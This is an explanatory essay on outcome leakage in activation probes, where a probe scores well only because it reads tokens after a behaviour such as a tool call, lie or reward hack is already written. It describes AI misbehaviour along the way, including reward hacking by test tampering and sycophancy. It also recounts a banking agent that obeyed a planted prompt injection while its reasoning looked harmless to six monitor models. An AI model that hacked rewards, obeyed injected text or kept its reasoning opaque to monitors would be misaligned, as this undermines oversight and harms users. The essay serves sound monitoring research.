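# Outcome leakage in behavioural probes: when a probe reads what the model has already written

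## Probes, labels and token positions

A behavioural probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to detect a behaviour such as lying, calling a tool, or reward hacking (in programming tasks, passing the tests by tampering with them). Training the probe does not change the model. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) give the usual argument for building one, which is that a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation behind its answer, and that a probe uses a fraction of the compute a second model would need as a monitor.

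That argument depends on the probe detecting something the output does not already show. A probe can score very well without doing this if its labels come from the model's output and its activations come from tokens after the behaviour has begun to appear there. It may only be recovering what anyone could learn by reading the output. Outcome leakage is the error of reporting such a success as detection of whatever led the model to the behaviour.

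*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked the model Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool was a function that sets the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it could not play the song. When the researchers steered it by adding a vector to its activations as it ran, it called the function and set the volume to 100. A probe for this behaviour has to distinguish replies that call the function from replies that refuse.

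### Tokens and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces refusals, function calls and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many recent models write before their answer. The chain of thought is made of ordinary tokens, and later tokens can depend on it.

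For each token, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer as having an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The vector at one position after one layer is an activation. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, so a 100-token reply produces 3,200 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and a researcher must decide which of them to use.

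Attention runs in one direction only. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced this architecture, each position of the text-writing part can attend to positions up to and including itself, and a mask blocks the rest. Since this holds at every layer, the activation at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ is a function of the first $t$ tokens and nothing else:

$$\mathbf{h}_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

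Later text therefore never changes an activation the model has already computed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this lets software store and reuse the intermediate results for past tokens. The same rule also makes the last position an attractive place to read, because it is the only one that can draw on the whole text.

The activation at position $t$ includes information about token $t$, and the model uses it to choose token $t+1$. This offset matters for leakage. When a reply opens with "I cannot", the last activation free of those words is at the token just before "I", because the activation at "I" already reflects the first word of the reply.

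### Two linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression turns that sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. With label $y_i = 1$ for a tool call and $y_i = 0$ for a refusal, fitting means finding the $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ that maximise

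$$\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\big] - \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2$$

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses this form. The sum rewards high probability on the correct label, and the last term penalises large weights. The penalty is included because, with 4,096 weights and a few hundred training examples, some choice of weights will separate almost any two groups, even if the labels are random. For the same reason, only accuracy on new examples is informative.

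The difference-of-means probe needs no fitting. A researcher averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative ones, and subtracts:

$$\boldsymbol{\theta} = \boldsymbol{\mu}^+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}^-, \qquad s(\mathbf{h}) = \boldsymbol{\theta}^\top \mathbf{h}$$

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two tool calls have activations (5, 1) and (3, 1), with mean (4, 1). Two refusals have activations (1, 3) and (1, 1), with mean (1, 2). Subtracting the refusal mean from the tool-call mean gives the direction (3, −1), and a new reply with activation (4, 1) scores 3×4 − 1×1 = 11.

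Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions from the same data. The difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups. Logistic regression uses every training example and, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, can separate the groups better when the line between their centres is not the best direction. Bajwa and Poesio point out that subtraction has an advantage on paired data, because it cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. But any average difference between the groups remains. Tool calls and refusals are worded differently, so wording is part of the direction.

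### AUROC

Probe papers mostly report AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Take four new replies and the direction (3, −1). The two tool calls have activations (4, 1) and (2, 2), which score 11 and 4. The two refusals have (2, 0) and (1, 2), which score 6 and 1. That makes four pairs of one call and one refusal. The call that scored 11 beats both refusals. The call that scored 4 beats the refusal at 1 and loses to the one at 6. Three wins out of four give an AUROC of 0.75. Had the weaker call scored 6 as well, its tie would have counted as half a win, and the figure would be 3.5/4, or 0.875. In general, with $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples,

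$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \phi(s_i^+ - s_j^-)$$

where $\phi$ is 1 for a positive difference, ½ for zero and 0 for a negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 100 to each of them does not change it. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it to accuracy because accuracy needs a cut-off score, and no single cut-off suits both kinds of probe. However, AUROC depends heavily on which pairs are compared. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward hacking in code, compares honest and cheating attempts only within the same programming problem and then averages over 239 problems, so a probe gains nothing by telling problems apart. This controls for differences between tasks but not for differences between the replies themselves, and AUROC does not show which differences between replies the probe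 used.

### The usual recipe

Building a behavioural probe starts with collecting model responses. Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B attempted programming problems, with up to three rounds of writing code and seeing test results. Their prompts explicitly allowed shortcuts, because under a neutral prompt the model took them in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs, too few to train on comfortably.

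The next step is to label each response as showing the behaviour or not. Here the team used GPT-5.4 as a judge. It received the problem, the original and final tests, the final files and the results of running them, and sorted each run into one of eight categories. Tampering with tests and hard-coding the expected outputs both count as positive. A second model labelled 107,035 of the runs and agreed with the judge on 95.9%, which suggests that the labels are reliable. It also means that the evidence for the label is easy to find in what the judge read. **Labelling is therefore one of the two steps at which leakage can enter**, because the output can reveal a label that was derived from it.

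Not all labels come from judges. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) take the label from the model's final answer to a two-option question. For deception, one of the behaviours they study, Bajwa and Poesio take the label from the prompt, which tells the assistant to be either honest or deceptive.

Once the transcript is labelled, the researcher runs the model over it again, feeding in the recorded tokens instead of sampling new ones, a method called teacher forcing. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so one pass over the whole text yields the same activations the model had while writing, apart from rounding, provided the model and the preceding context are the same. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) generates the text first and extracts the activations afterwards. Teacher forcing also works on text the model did not write.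 Bajwa and Poesio placed a half-finished true statement about Pluto in the assistant's turn, once under the honest prompt and once under the deceptive one, so the activations show the model processing words that somebody else chose.

Teacher forcing is cheap and convenient, and it puts every position of the transcript within equal reach, including those after the behaviour has appeared. **The reading position is the other step at which leakage can enter.** Some researchers take a single token. Others pool, which means combining several tokens into one score. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compare four simple ways of pooling activations: the mean, the maximum of each number, the last token alone, and a weighted sum. An attention probe learns the weights from the data. Jiang and colleagues average the eight highest token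 scores in a turn of up to 600 tokens, which favours the places where the evidence is most blatant. For a linear probe with mean pooling it makes no difference whether one averages the activations or the scores, since

$$\mathbf{w}^\top \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \mathbf{h}_t\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_t$$

Either way, the same number combines tokens from before and after the behaviour began. Training on single tokens can also fail to separate the two. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) gives every token of a reply the label of the whole turn, so the opening words of a sycophantic answer get the same label as the flattery that comes later. The paper therefore takes its main result from an early window, between 5% and 10% of the way through the reply.

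Last, the researcher fits the probe and tests it on examples it has not seen. Jiang and colleagues trained on 375 programming problems and tested on 315 others. Splitting the data this way detects whether a probe has memorised its training problems, but it cannot detect leakage, because the behaviour is written out in the test transcripts too.

The two choices vary independently, as five set-ups show:

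| Probe | What fixes the label | Where the probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues, tool use | Whether the model calls a tool | Nine positions, from just before the chain of thought to the first token after it |
| Cox and colleagues, two-option questions | The model's final answer | The last token before the chain of thought |
| Bajwa and Poesio, deception | The prompt | A half-finished true statement, identical in both classes |
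| Bajwa and Poesio, sycophancy | Whether the reply agrees with a false claim | The tokens of that reply |
| Jiang and colleagues, reward hacking | A judge's reading of the final files | The tokens the model generated, or only those inside code blocks |

For the sycophancy and reward-hacking probes, both the label and the activations come from the text that shows the behaviour. A high score could therefore reflect leakage, but does not prove it. As a precaution, Bajwa and Poesio include honest replies that agree with a user who is right (29% of the honest replies), so agreeable wording alone does not determine the label. Their deception set-up avoids the overlap between label and activations, but it is open to prompt leakage, because activations on the statement about Pluto can still contain information from the word "deceptive" in the prompt.

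Outcome leakage can also occur at token positions before the reply. In the "Baby Shark" case, the model's chain of thought already contains the words "I should inform the user that I can't play the song", so a probe at the end of that reasoning would read what is effectively a refusal.

### The last token of a tool call

Suppose a researcher collects 100 replies that call the volume function and 100 that decline, labels each by whether it contains a call, and trains a probe on the last token of the reply. The probe's AUROC is 1.0 or very close to it.

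The probe's accuracy is expected to be high, because a call such as `set_volume(volume=100)` ends in a bracket and a refusal ends in a full stop. Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on which token it is, so even a probe with no access to the model's computation would get all 10,000 pairs right. If every transcript ends with the same end-of-turn marker, the last token no longer separates the classes, but attention can still bring the function name or the word "cannot" into the marker's activation from earlier in the reply. Many systems write tool calls in JSON, a data format full of braces and quotation marks, which makes the two kinds of reply differ even more, and a one-line text search would separate them as well as the probe does.

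After the user's request, a model might give exactly even odds to two first tokens, one that opens a function call and one that opens a refusal, with the rest of the response following from whichever token the software draws. These experiments normally sample at random, so only the even odds are contrived. Nothing in the model before the draw favours either outcome, so across repeated runs of the request no probe reading there could beat an AUROC of 0.5, while the probe on the last token would still score 1.0.

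## Trace and disposition: a definition of outcome leakage

In the even-odds example, two probes on the same model differ by half a point of AUROC. Only the amount the model had written when the researcher recorded the activation changed between them. A definition of outcome leakage therefore has to start with what an activation can contain at each position.

### What goes into an activation

Split the tokens in the earlier formula for an activation into the prompt $x$ and the response $r_1, r_2, \dots$, and write $\theta$ for the model's weights. At any given layer, position $t$ of the response then has the activation

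$$\mathbf{h}_t = F_\theta(x, r_1, \dots, r_t)$$

with $\mathbf{h}_0$ standing for the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. **The weights, the prompt and the text so far are the only three sources of information in an activation**, as long as nobody steers the model. Random sampling leaves its mark only through the tokens it picks. A plan that the model formed twenty tokens ago and never put into words can still affect $\mathbf{h}_t$, because attention reaches back to earlier activations, but those are functions of the same weights and the same text.

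The activations preserve almost all of the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in standard models two different texts almost surely give different activations at the last token, and they found no collision in billions of comparisons on six models. Their algorithm also recovers the text one token at a time. Given the first $t-1$ tokens, it tries vocabulary entries at position $t$ until one reproduces the observed activation. A linear probe can't recover the text this way, but telling a tool call from a refusal is much easier because it takes only one bit of information about the text.

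Suppose a judge assigns the label by reading the response, so that $y = g(r)$, and the onset is at position $\tau$. From $\tau$ on, the tokens already written determine $y$, and the activation carries information about those tokens. A probe there can therefore reach an AUROC of 1.0 regardless of what led the model to the behaviour. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, designed an experiment around this problem. One AI agent holds a secret, such as a software credential, and another presses for it over as many as 20 rounds. Raghav scores the secret-holder's calls to the model only up to the first call that reveals the secret, because every later call has the secret in its input.

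Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a model's activations cannot hold more information about a label than the text does. With the weights fixed, the activations are a deterministic function of the text, and processing cannot add information. So no probe could beat an ideal reader of the same text, though that reader would have to know how this particular model continues any given text, which amounts to having its weights. A probe can offer access to a forecast that the model has already partly computed, but only until the behaviour's onset, because after that there is nothing left to forecast about it.

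The formula also has no term for who wrote $r_1, \dots, r_t$. A lie therefore gives the same activations whether a researcher inserts it by teacher forcing or the model produces it after the same prompt. Those activations may still contain some information about how likely the model was to write the lie. A high score on those tokens does not show whether the probe used that information or only the lie itself.

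### Disposition

The disposition is the state of the model, given its weights and the text so far, that makes the behaviour likely before it appears. Its strength at a position $t$ before the onset is a probability:

$$d_t = P_\theta(y = 1 \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_t)$$

At $t = 0$ the disposition depends only on the prompt. Philosophers have long tied dispositions to what would happen under given conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that calling something soluble goes with saying that it would dissolve if put into water. Here the condition is that the model continues from this point, and a researcher can let it do so many times and count the outcomes.

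Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, did this for prompt injections, which are instructions that a third party plants in material an AI agent will read. They replayed each episode exactly up to the step where the agent first read the planted instruction, then ran the rest four or eight times and recorded how often the agent complied. Doing this at every token of a long text would take a lot of compute. Because these probabilities mostly change smoothly, with a few sharp jumps, *Forking Fast* (2026) can reduce the compute about fourfold.

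One of Jia and colleagues' cases shows a disposition without a trace. The planted text told a banking agent to change the account password. By halfway through its reasoning, the agent had looked for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear, without mentioning a password or the planted text. It then changed the password, both in that run and in all four continuations from the same point. Six language models acting as monitors read the reasoning and rated compliance as very unlikely. Four continuations are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.99, but $d_t$ was clearly high while the text looked harmless, which is the sort of case people want probes for.

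**A disposition is different from the belief or goal that may cause it.** In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) list several processes that can produce the same surface behaviour: following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, applying a "finish the task" habit learned from rewards, or pursuing a real internal goal. A model that deceives in 80% of its runs has $d_0 = 0.8$ whichever process causes the deception, so even a probe that tracked $d_0$ perfectly would not reveal the process.

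Some philosophers would object to this separation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, the view that believing something is simply having a suitable set of dispositions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) ascribes a belief to a system to the extent that this helps predict its behaviour. But both views base belief on a pattern across many actual and possible circumstances, and $d_t$ is one number for one behaviour after one text. A researcher would need many such numbers before calling the pattern a belief.

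### The definition

Outcome leakage fits a general concept that statisticians already use. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) credits Kaufman and colleagues with defining leakage as the introduction of information about the target that would not legitimately be available when the prediction is made. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) counts "post-outcome information" as a form of leakage, and recommends specifying the time of prediction and removing every variable unavailable at that time. For a behavioural probe, the time of prediction is a token position.

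Outcome leakage occurs when a probe succeeds because of the trace and a researcher reports the success as detection of the disposition. A filter that scans finished replies for lies can legitimately rely on the text of the lie. The same filter, with the same AUROC, becomes a case of outcome leakage if someone cites its result as evidence that the model was about to lie.

How much a high score means depends on where the label comes from and where the probe reads:

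| | Activations from before the onset | Activations from after the onset |
|---|---|---|
| **Label read from the output** | The probe forecasts the behaviour. The trace cannot explain the score. The disposition can, and so can incidental features of the prompt. | Nothing follows about the disposition, because the text already settles the label. |
| **Label established independently** | The activations reflect whatever fixed the label, for example an instruction to deceive. Whether the model would go on to deceive is a separate matter. | It depends on the wording. If the classes are worded differently, the trace can explain the score. If the visible text is the same, something else must. |

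Raghav's probe is in the top left cell because it reads the last token of the input, before the model generates anything in that call. Jiang and colleagues' reward-hacking probe is in the top right, so its score is uninformative about disposition, but the probe is no worse at detecting hacks already under way.

The label in the bottom row has to come from something other than the response, usually an instruction, as in Bajwa and Poesio's deception set-up. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses a similar design and drops the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe is given "The blue whale is the..." but not the "largest" or "smallest" that follows. The label can also come from reruns. Jia and colleagues recommend labelling each starting point with its compliance rate, because up to 21% of their single-run labels recorded the less likely outcome. Pairing such a label with an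 early activation is the most direct test of whether a probe reads disposition, but it requires several runs per example.

### Why a late reader wins by 0.20

Suppose a researcher has a large set of prompts, half of which produce the behaviour 80% of the time and half 20% of the time. The researcher samples one response to each, and half the responses are positive overall. The best possible probe at $\mathbf{h}_0$ perfectly distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. It cannot predict the outcomes any more accurately than that distinction allows, because the remaining uncertainty comes from random draws that have not happened yet.

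Of the positive responses, 80% come from the 80% prompts. Of the negative ones, only 20% do. Pairing a random positive with a random negative gives four cases:

| Positive comes from | Negative comes from | Share of pairs | Early probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% prompt | 20% prompt | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | wins |
| 80% prompt | 80% prompt | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | ties |
| 20% prompt | 20% prompt | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | ties |
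| 20% prompt | 80% prompt | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | loses |

The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80. A probe placed after the onset scores 1.00, as does anyone who reads the text there. The gap of 0.20 measures how much of the outcome the sampling decided, and is not evidence of a hidden signal that strengthens as the model writes.

As in the even-odds example, repeated samples from one prompt all have the same $\mathbf{h}_0$, so all pairs tie and the early probe's AUROC is exactly 0.5. Jia and colleagues prove this for any monitor whose score depends only on the shared starting point. Researchers can therefore check an "early" probe by rerunning one prompt. If the probe's AUROC exceeds 0.5 by more than chance explains in a small sample, information from after the split must have reached it, and they should look for an error in the token positions.

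Ordinary evaluations hide this 0.5, because they pool all the prompts. Jia and colleagues write the pooled score as a weighted average,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \kappa\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\kappa)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the share of positive–negative pairs that come from the same starting point. With 100 prompts and ten runs of each, split 8–2 or 2–8 as the probabilities suggest, there are 500 positives and 500 negatives, hence 250,000 pairs. Each prompt contributes 16 pairs of its own, 1,600 in total, so $\kappa$ is 0.0064. The pooled score stays at 0.80 although the probe cannot say anything about which run of a given prompt will go wrong.

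In the example, the prompt accounts for 36% of the variance in outcomes, because the probabilities have a variance of 0.3² = 0.09 out of a total of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Jia and colleagues measured the corresponding share for Qwen3-8B at the moment it read a planted instruction, and found 91% when the model acted without a chain of thought and 62% when it reasoned first. Without a chain of thought, a perfect early monitor could reach an AUROC of about 0.99, so chance explains almost none of an early probe's errors. An early probe's score is hard to interpret without knowing this maximum.

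### Hard cases

Suppose a researcher collects deceptive replies from one model and runs a second model over them. The labels correctly describe the text, and a probe trained on the second model's activations can separate the classes perfectly even if that model had almost no disposition to deceive. Under the definition, this is outcome leakage if the researcher presents the result as evidence of the second model's intent.

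This case is harder than it looks because models process their own text differently from other text. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026), five models each read answers to the same 20 prompts from all five, and each was most certain about the next token when reading its own answers. The paper traces part of the effect to an internal measure of surprise, which tracks how unlikely the latest token was under the model's previous prediction. This fits the formula, since surprise is a function of the weights and the text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found cruder cues, such as hidden formatting tags that some software had inserted into one model's messages. Removing the tags substantially changed how often models disowned the text. So if a data set's deceptive replies come from another author and its honest replies come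 from the model itself, a probe can succeed by detecting unfamiliar text.

An intervention can change whether a model treats text as its own without changing the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers forced the unrelated word "bread" into a model's reply, and the model later disowned it as an accident. When they also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended, although the visible text was the same. The injected vector was a fourth source of information, which an ordinary transcript does not have.

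A volume call has a clear beginning, but a plan to cheat may take shape over hundreds of tokens of reasoning, and two careful readers could place its onset fifty tokens apart. Jia and colleagues' reruns suggest that the underlying process is also gradual. On the banking tasks, among starting points where the outcome varied, the first 30% of the reasoning fixed 36% of the remaining variance, and the first 70% fixed 62%.

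The cautious choice is to put the onset at the earliest token where a competent reader could recognise the behaviour, even if the official label depends on a later act. In Raghav's experiment with gpt-oss-20b, a call is labelled a leak only if the secret appears in the public output, but one of the probes reads the private reasoning before it, where the model may already have written out the secret. Raghav searched the reasoning for the secret's keywords, and the search did no better than chance at identifying the leaking calls. This rules out the simplest form of outcome leakage, though a keyword search would miss a plan worded differently.

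A probe may also respond to words that merely name the behaviour, a problem that *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) calls "lexical leakage". The paper uses a model's activations to read its leaning between walking and driving while it deliberates, and 89 of the 110 readings came from passages with both words nearby. Eight readings came from spans that contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk". Five of those still gave "walk", which is some evidence that the probe was not just reading the words, though the sample is very small.

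When a model sees its own first words and continues in the same way, the trace of one act is a cause of the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into a model's earlier turns and found that more errors made the model less accurate at turn 100. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier mistakes can mislead models even on problems where they were initially confident. A probe that reads after the first error and predicts a second may therefore be reading a real disposition that the first error helped to create.

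Naming the act that the label refers to resolves the problem. A probe that reads an activation after the first error in a transcript leaks if the label is whether the transcript contains any error. If the label is instead whether the next turn contains an error, the same activation comes before the labelled act and the forecast is legitimate, though it may not be impressive, since counting the errors so far could give a similar forecast. In the even-odds example, the disposition to call the function rises from 0.5 to nearly 1 as soon as the software draws the first token. A probe that reads just after that token correctly measures the disposition at that moment, but its result is not evidence of an earlier decision.

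### Errors that resemble outcome leakage

Prompt leakage comes from the part of the formula before the response. If the 80% prompts in the worked example were also longer, a probe for length would reach 0.80 too, and reading at an earlier position would not help. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), the prompt alone shifted one model's probe output as much as the label did.

A different failure occurs when the same example, or a near copy, appears in both the training and the test data. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) surveys leakage errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. It lists duplicates separately from illegitimate features, which are inputs the model should not have had. Outcome leakage is a case of illegitimate features. A better split of the data, such as Raghav's, which keeps reruns with a shared history on the same side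 of the split, removes duplicates but not the trace.

A probe can also be flexible enough to learn the labels by itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. Their probes assigned parts of speech to words from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn such a task by memorising which word has which tag. They call the difference between real and control accuracy selectivity:

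| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The network gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one, so its high accuracy says much less about ELMo.

Some researchers dispute the inference. Pimentel and colleagues argue that there is no difference between a probe learning a task and the activations encoding it, and that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels, after its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on a control task.

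Whether a control task detects outcome leakage depends on what it randomises. For example, the probe on the last token of a tool call separates a closing bracket from a full stop. If the researcher shuffles the labels among the replies, a probe trained on the shuffled labels scores about 0.5, and the original looks selective even though its success comes entirely from punctuation. If each type of final token instead gets a fixed random label, as in Hewitt and Liang's design, the control is as easy as the real task and selectivity drops to zero. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control, but they were designed to test for a suspected shortcut based on position in the reasoning, not to detect a probe that reads the words themselves. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, and the other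 shuffles the real labels within each position.

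## How the reading position changes what a score means

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception on one data set. One reads the final token of each statement, another reads every token of the reply except the last five, and a third reads the model's "yes" or "no" when a researcher asks afterwards whether it lied. Because these probes read such different text, the same AUROC from each would support different claims.

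The usual reading positions run from the user's request to an exchange after the reply:

| Reading position | Text the activation can reflect | What could explain a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's instruction | The instruction | What the user asked for |
| Last prompt token | The whole prompt | The disposition, or prompt leakage |
| A point along the chain of thought | The prompt and the reasoning so far | The disposition, or a plan already written down |
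| Last token of the chain of thought | The prompt and all of the reasoning | The disposition, or the written conclusion |
| Answer token | All of the above and the answer | The answer itself |
| Average over the response | A mixture, from the first response token to the last | Any difference between the replies, including their format |
| Follow-up question | The whole exchange, the question and often the answer to it | The original reply, or what the model now says about it |

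Prompt leakage is possible in every row. Outcome leakage becomes possible at the onset of the behaviour, which falls in different rows for different behaviours. The onset can fall within the chain of thought, as it did in the "Baby Shark" case.

### Two positions inside the prompt

The last prompt token is usually not a word the user wrote, because chat software wraps each instruction in a template that puts a few fixed markers after the user's last word. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the activations on either side of those markers, having noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when the markers are missing.

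Zhao and colleagues sorted instructions into four groups by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the model refused it. The activations for the two ordinary groups, refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones, formed separate clusters. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes fell into. At the last token of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model went on to accept were closer to the refused harmful ones. At the last prompt token, they were closer to the accepted harmless ones. Harmless instructions that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The first position therefore seems to reflect whether the instruction is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse it.

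The markers are the same for every instruction, so the text up to either position contains the same information, and a text baseline would score the same at both. The difference in the probe's scores must come from what the model computed over the few marker tokens.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises an objection to its own interpretation. The model may have misjudged the instructions it handled wrongly, in which case the last prompt token would still reflect harmfulness as the model misperceived it. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity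 of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean identical and 0 perpendicular.

This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the later one represents a decision not to help. In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers suggested that the refusal direction mostly carries the signal for producing refusal words. A probe at the last prompt token may therefore be detecting that the next word will be "Sorry".

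The earlier position has its own problem, because each instruction ends on a different word and a probe may succeed partly by detecting that word. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in nearly all of its runs, the last word explained how strongly an activation pointed along a harm direction.

A probe can also score low at the last prompt token when the model represents the information at other tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how models judge a text's authorship before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Probes on the text's own tokens worked about equally well before and after. At the position where the model forms its answer, probes decoded authorship less well after post-training in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts. A researcher who probed only that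 position could have wrongly concluded that post-training had removed the information.

### A signal that fades as the answer begins

If a probe depends on the trace, its score should rise as the model writes. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for some models in *Detection Without Correction*. They gave seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict whether each answer would be wrong. The probes read at the last prompt token (the paper's "position 0") and at each of the first four tokens of the answer.

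| Model | AUROC before any output | AUROC at the fourth token | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.864 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.596 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.680 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.054 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.989 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.038 |

Three of the four largest models show a decline, and the fourth is flat, but the evidence for the decline is weak. The paper reports that Pythia-1.4B remains significant after a Holm correction, which adjusts for running several tests. With seven tests, however, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and Pythia-1.4B's is 0.012.

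Even if the decline between position 0 and the fourth token is real, it doesn't mean that the activations lost information about the error. In the main experiment the models always chose their most probable token, so the prompt and the weights determined the whole answer from the start. But a linear probe may extract the relevant information more easily at some positions than at others.

Leakage is also less of a threat for this label than for tool calls. A reader has to know the fact to tell that a trivia answer is wrong, because the wording alone doesn't show it. The model also may not have reached its answer after four tokens.

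The signal a probe can read before the model writes anything is too weak to make a good detector. For Pythia-6.9B, the model's average confidence in the tokens it wrote reached an AUROC of 0.761, against 0.660 for the best probe. Confidence was also the better detector in the four other models with at least 410 million parameters. But as Roy and colleagues point out, confidence can only be measured once the model has written a reply, so only the probe can give a warning beforehand.

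The signal can return later in a reply. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer at any length and located the exact answer tokens, the ones that determine whether the reply is right or wrong if changed, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the probe scored 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the exact answer and 0.71 at the last token of the reply. On mathematics questions, the scores at those positions were 0.72, 0.92 and 0.74. The signal was strong just after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the answer.

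At "Hartford" the probe can read which answer the model gave, which it couldn't do before. Some of the gain could come from learning which answers tend to be wrong. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) separates the two questions well. A probe at the last prompt token tests for a sign that the model may be about to hallucinate, while one at the last answer token tests whether the activation of a finished answer reflects its faithfulness. Orgad and colleagues object to the earlier position because repeated samples from one prompt all get the same score there. But this also means that the answer's text cannot explain the score.

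In these trivia results, the last token of the reply has neither advantage, but *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a common default. The paper takes its reading at the end of the first sentence instead, because models have often stated their answer by then.

### Partway through the reasoning

A position such as "token 48" can fall before the answer in one response and after it in another. To account for this, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used 48 tokens, the longest opening in which at least 75% of training responses had not yet stated an answer, and tested only on held-out responses that passed the same check. On the 412 responses that passed this filter, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. The filter missed answers introduced by a bold "Final Answer" heading,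 and 15 of the 412 responses had already stated their answer that way.

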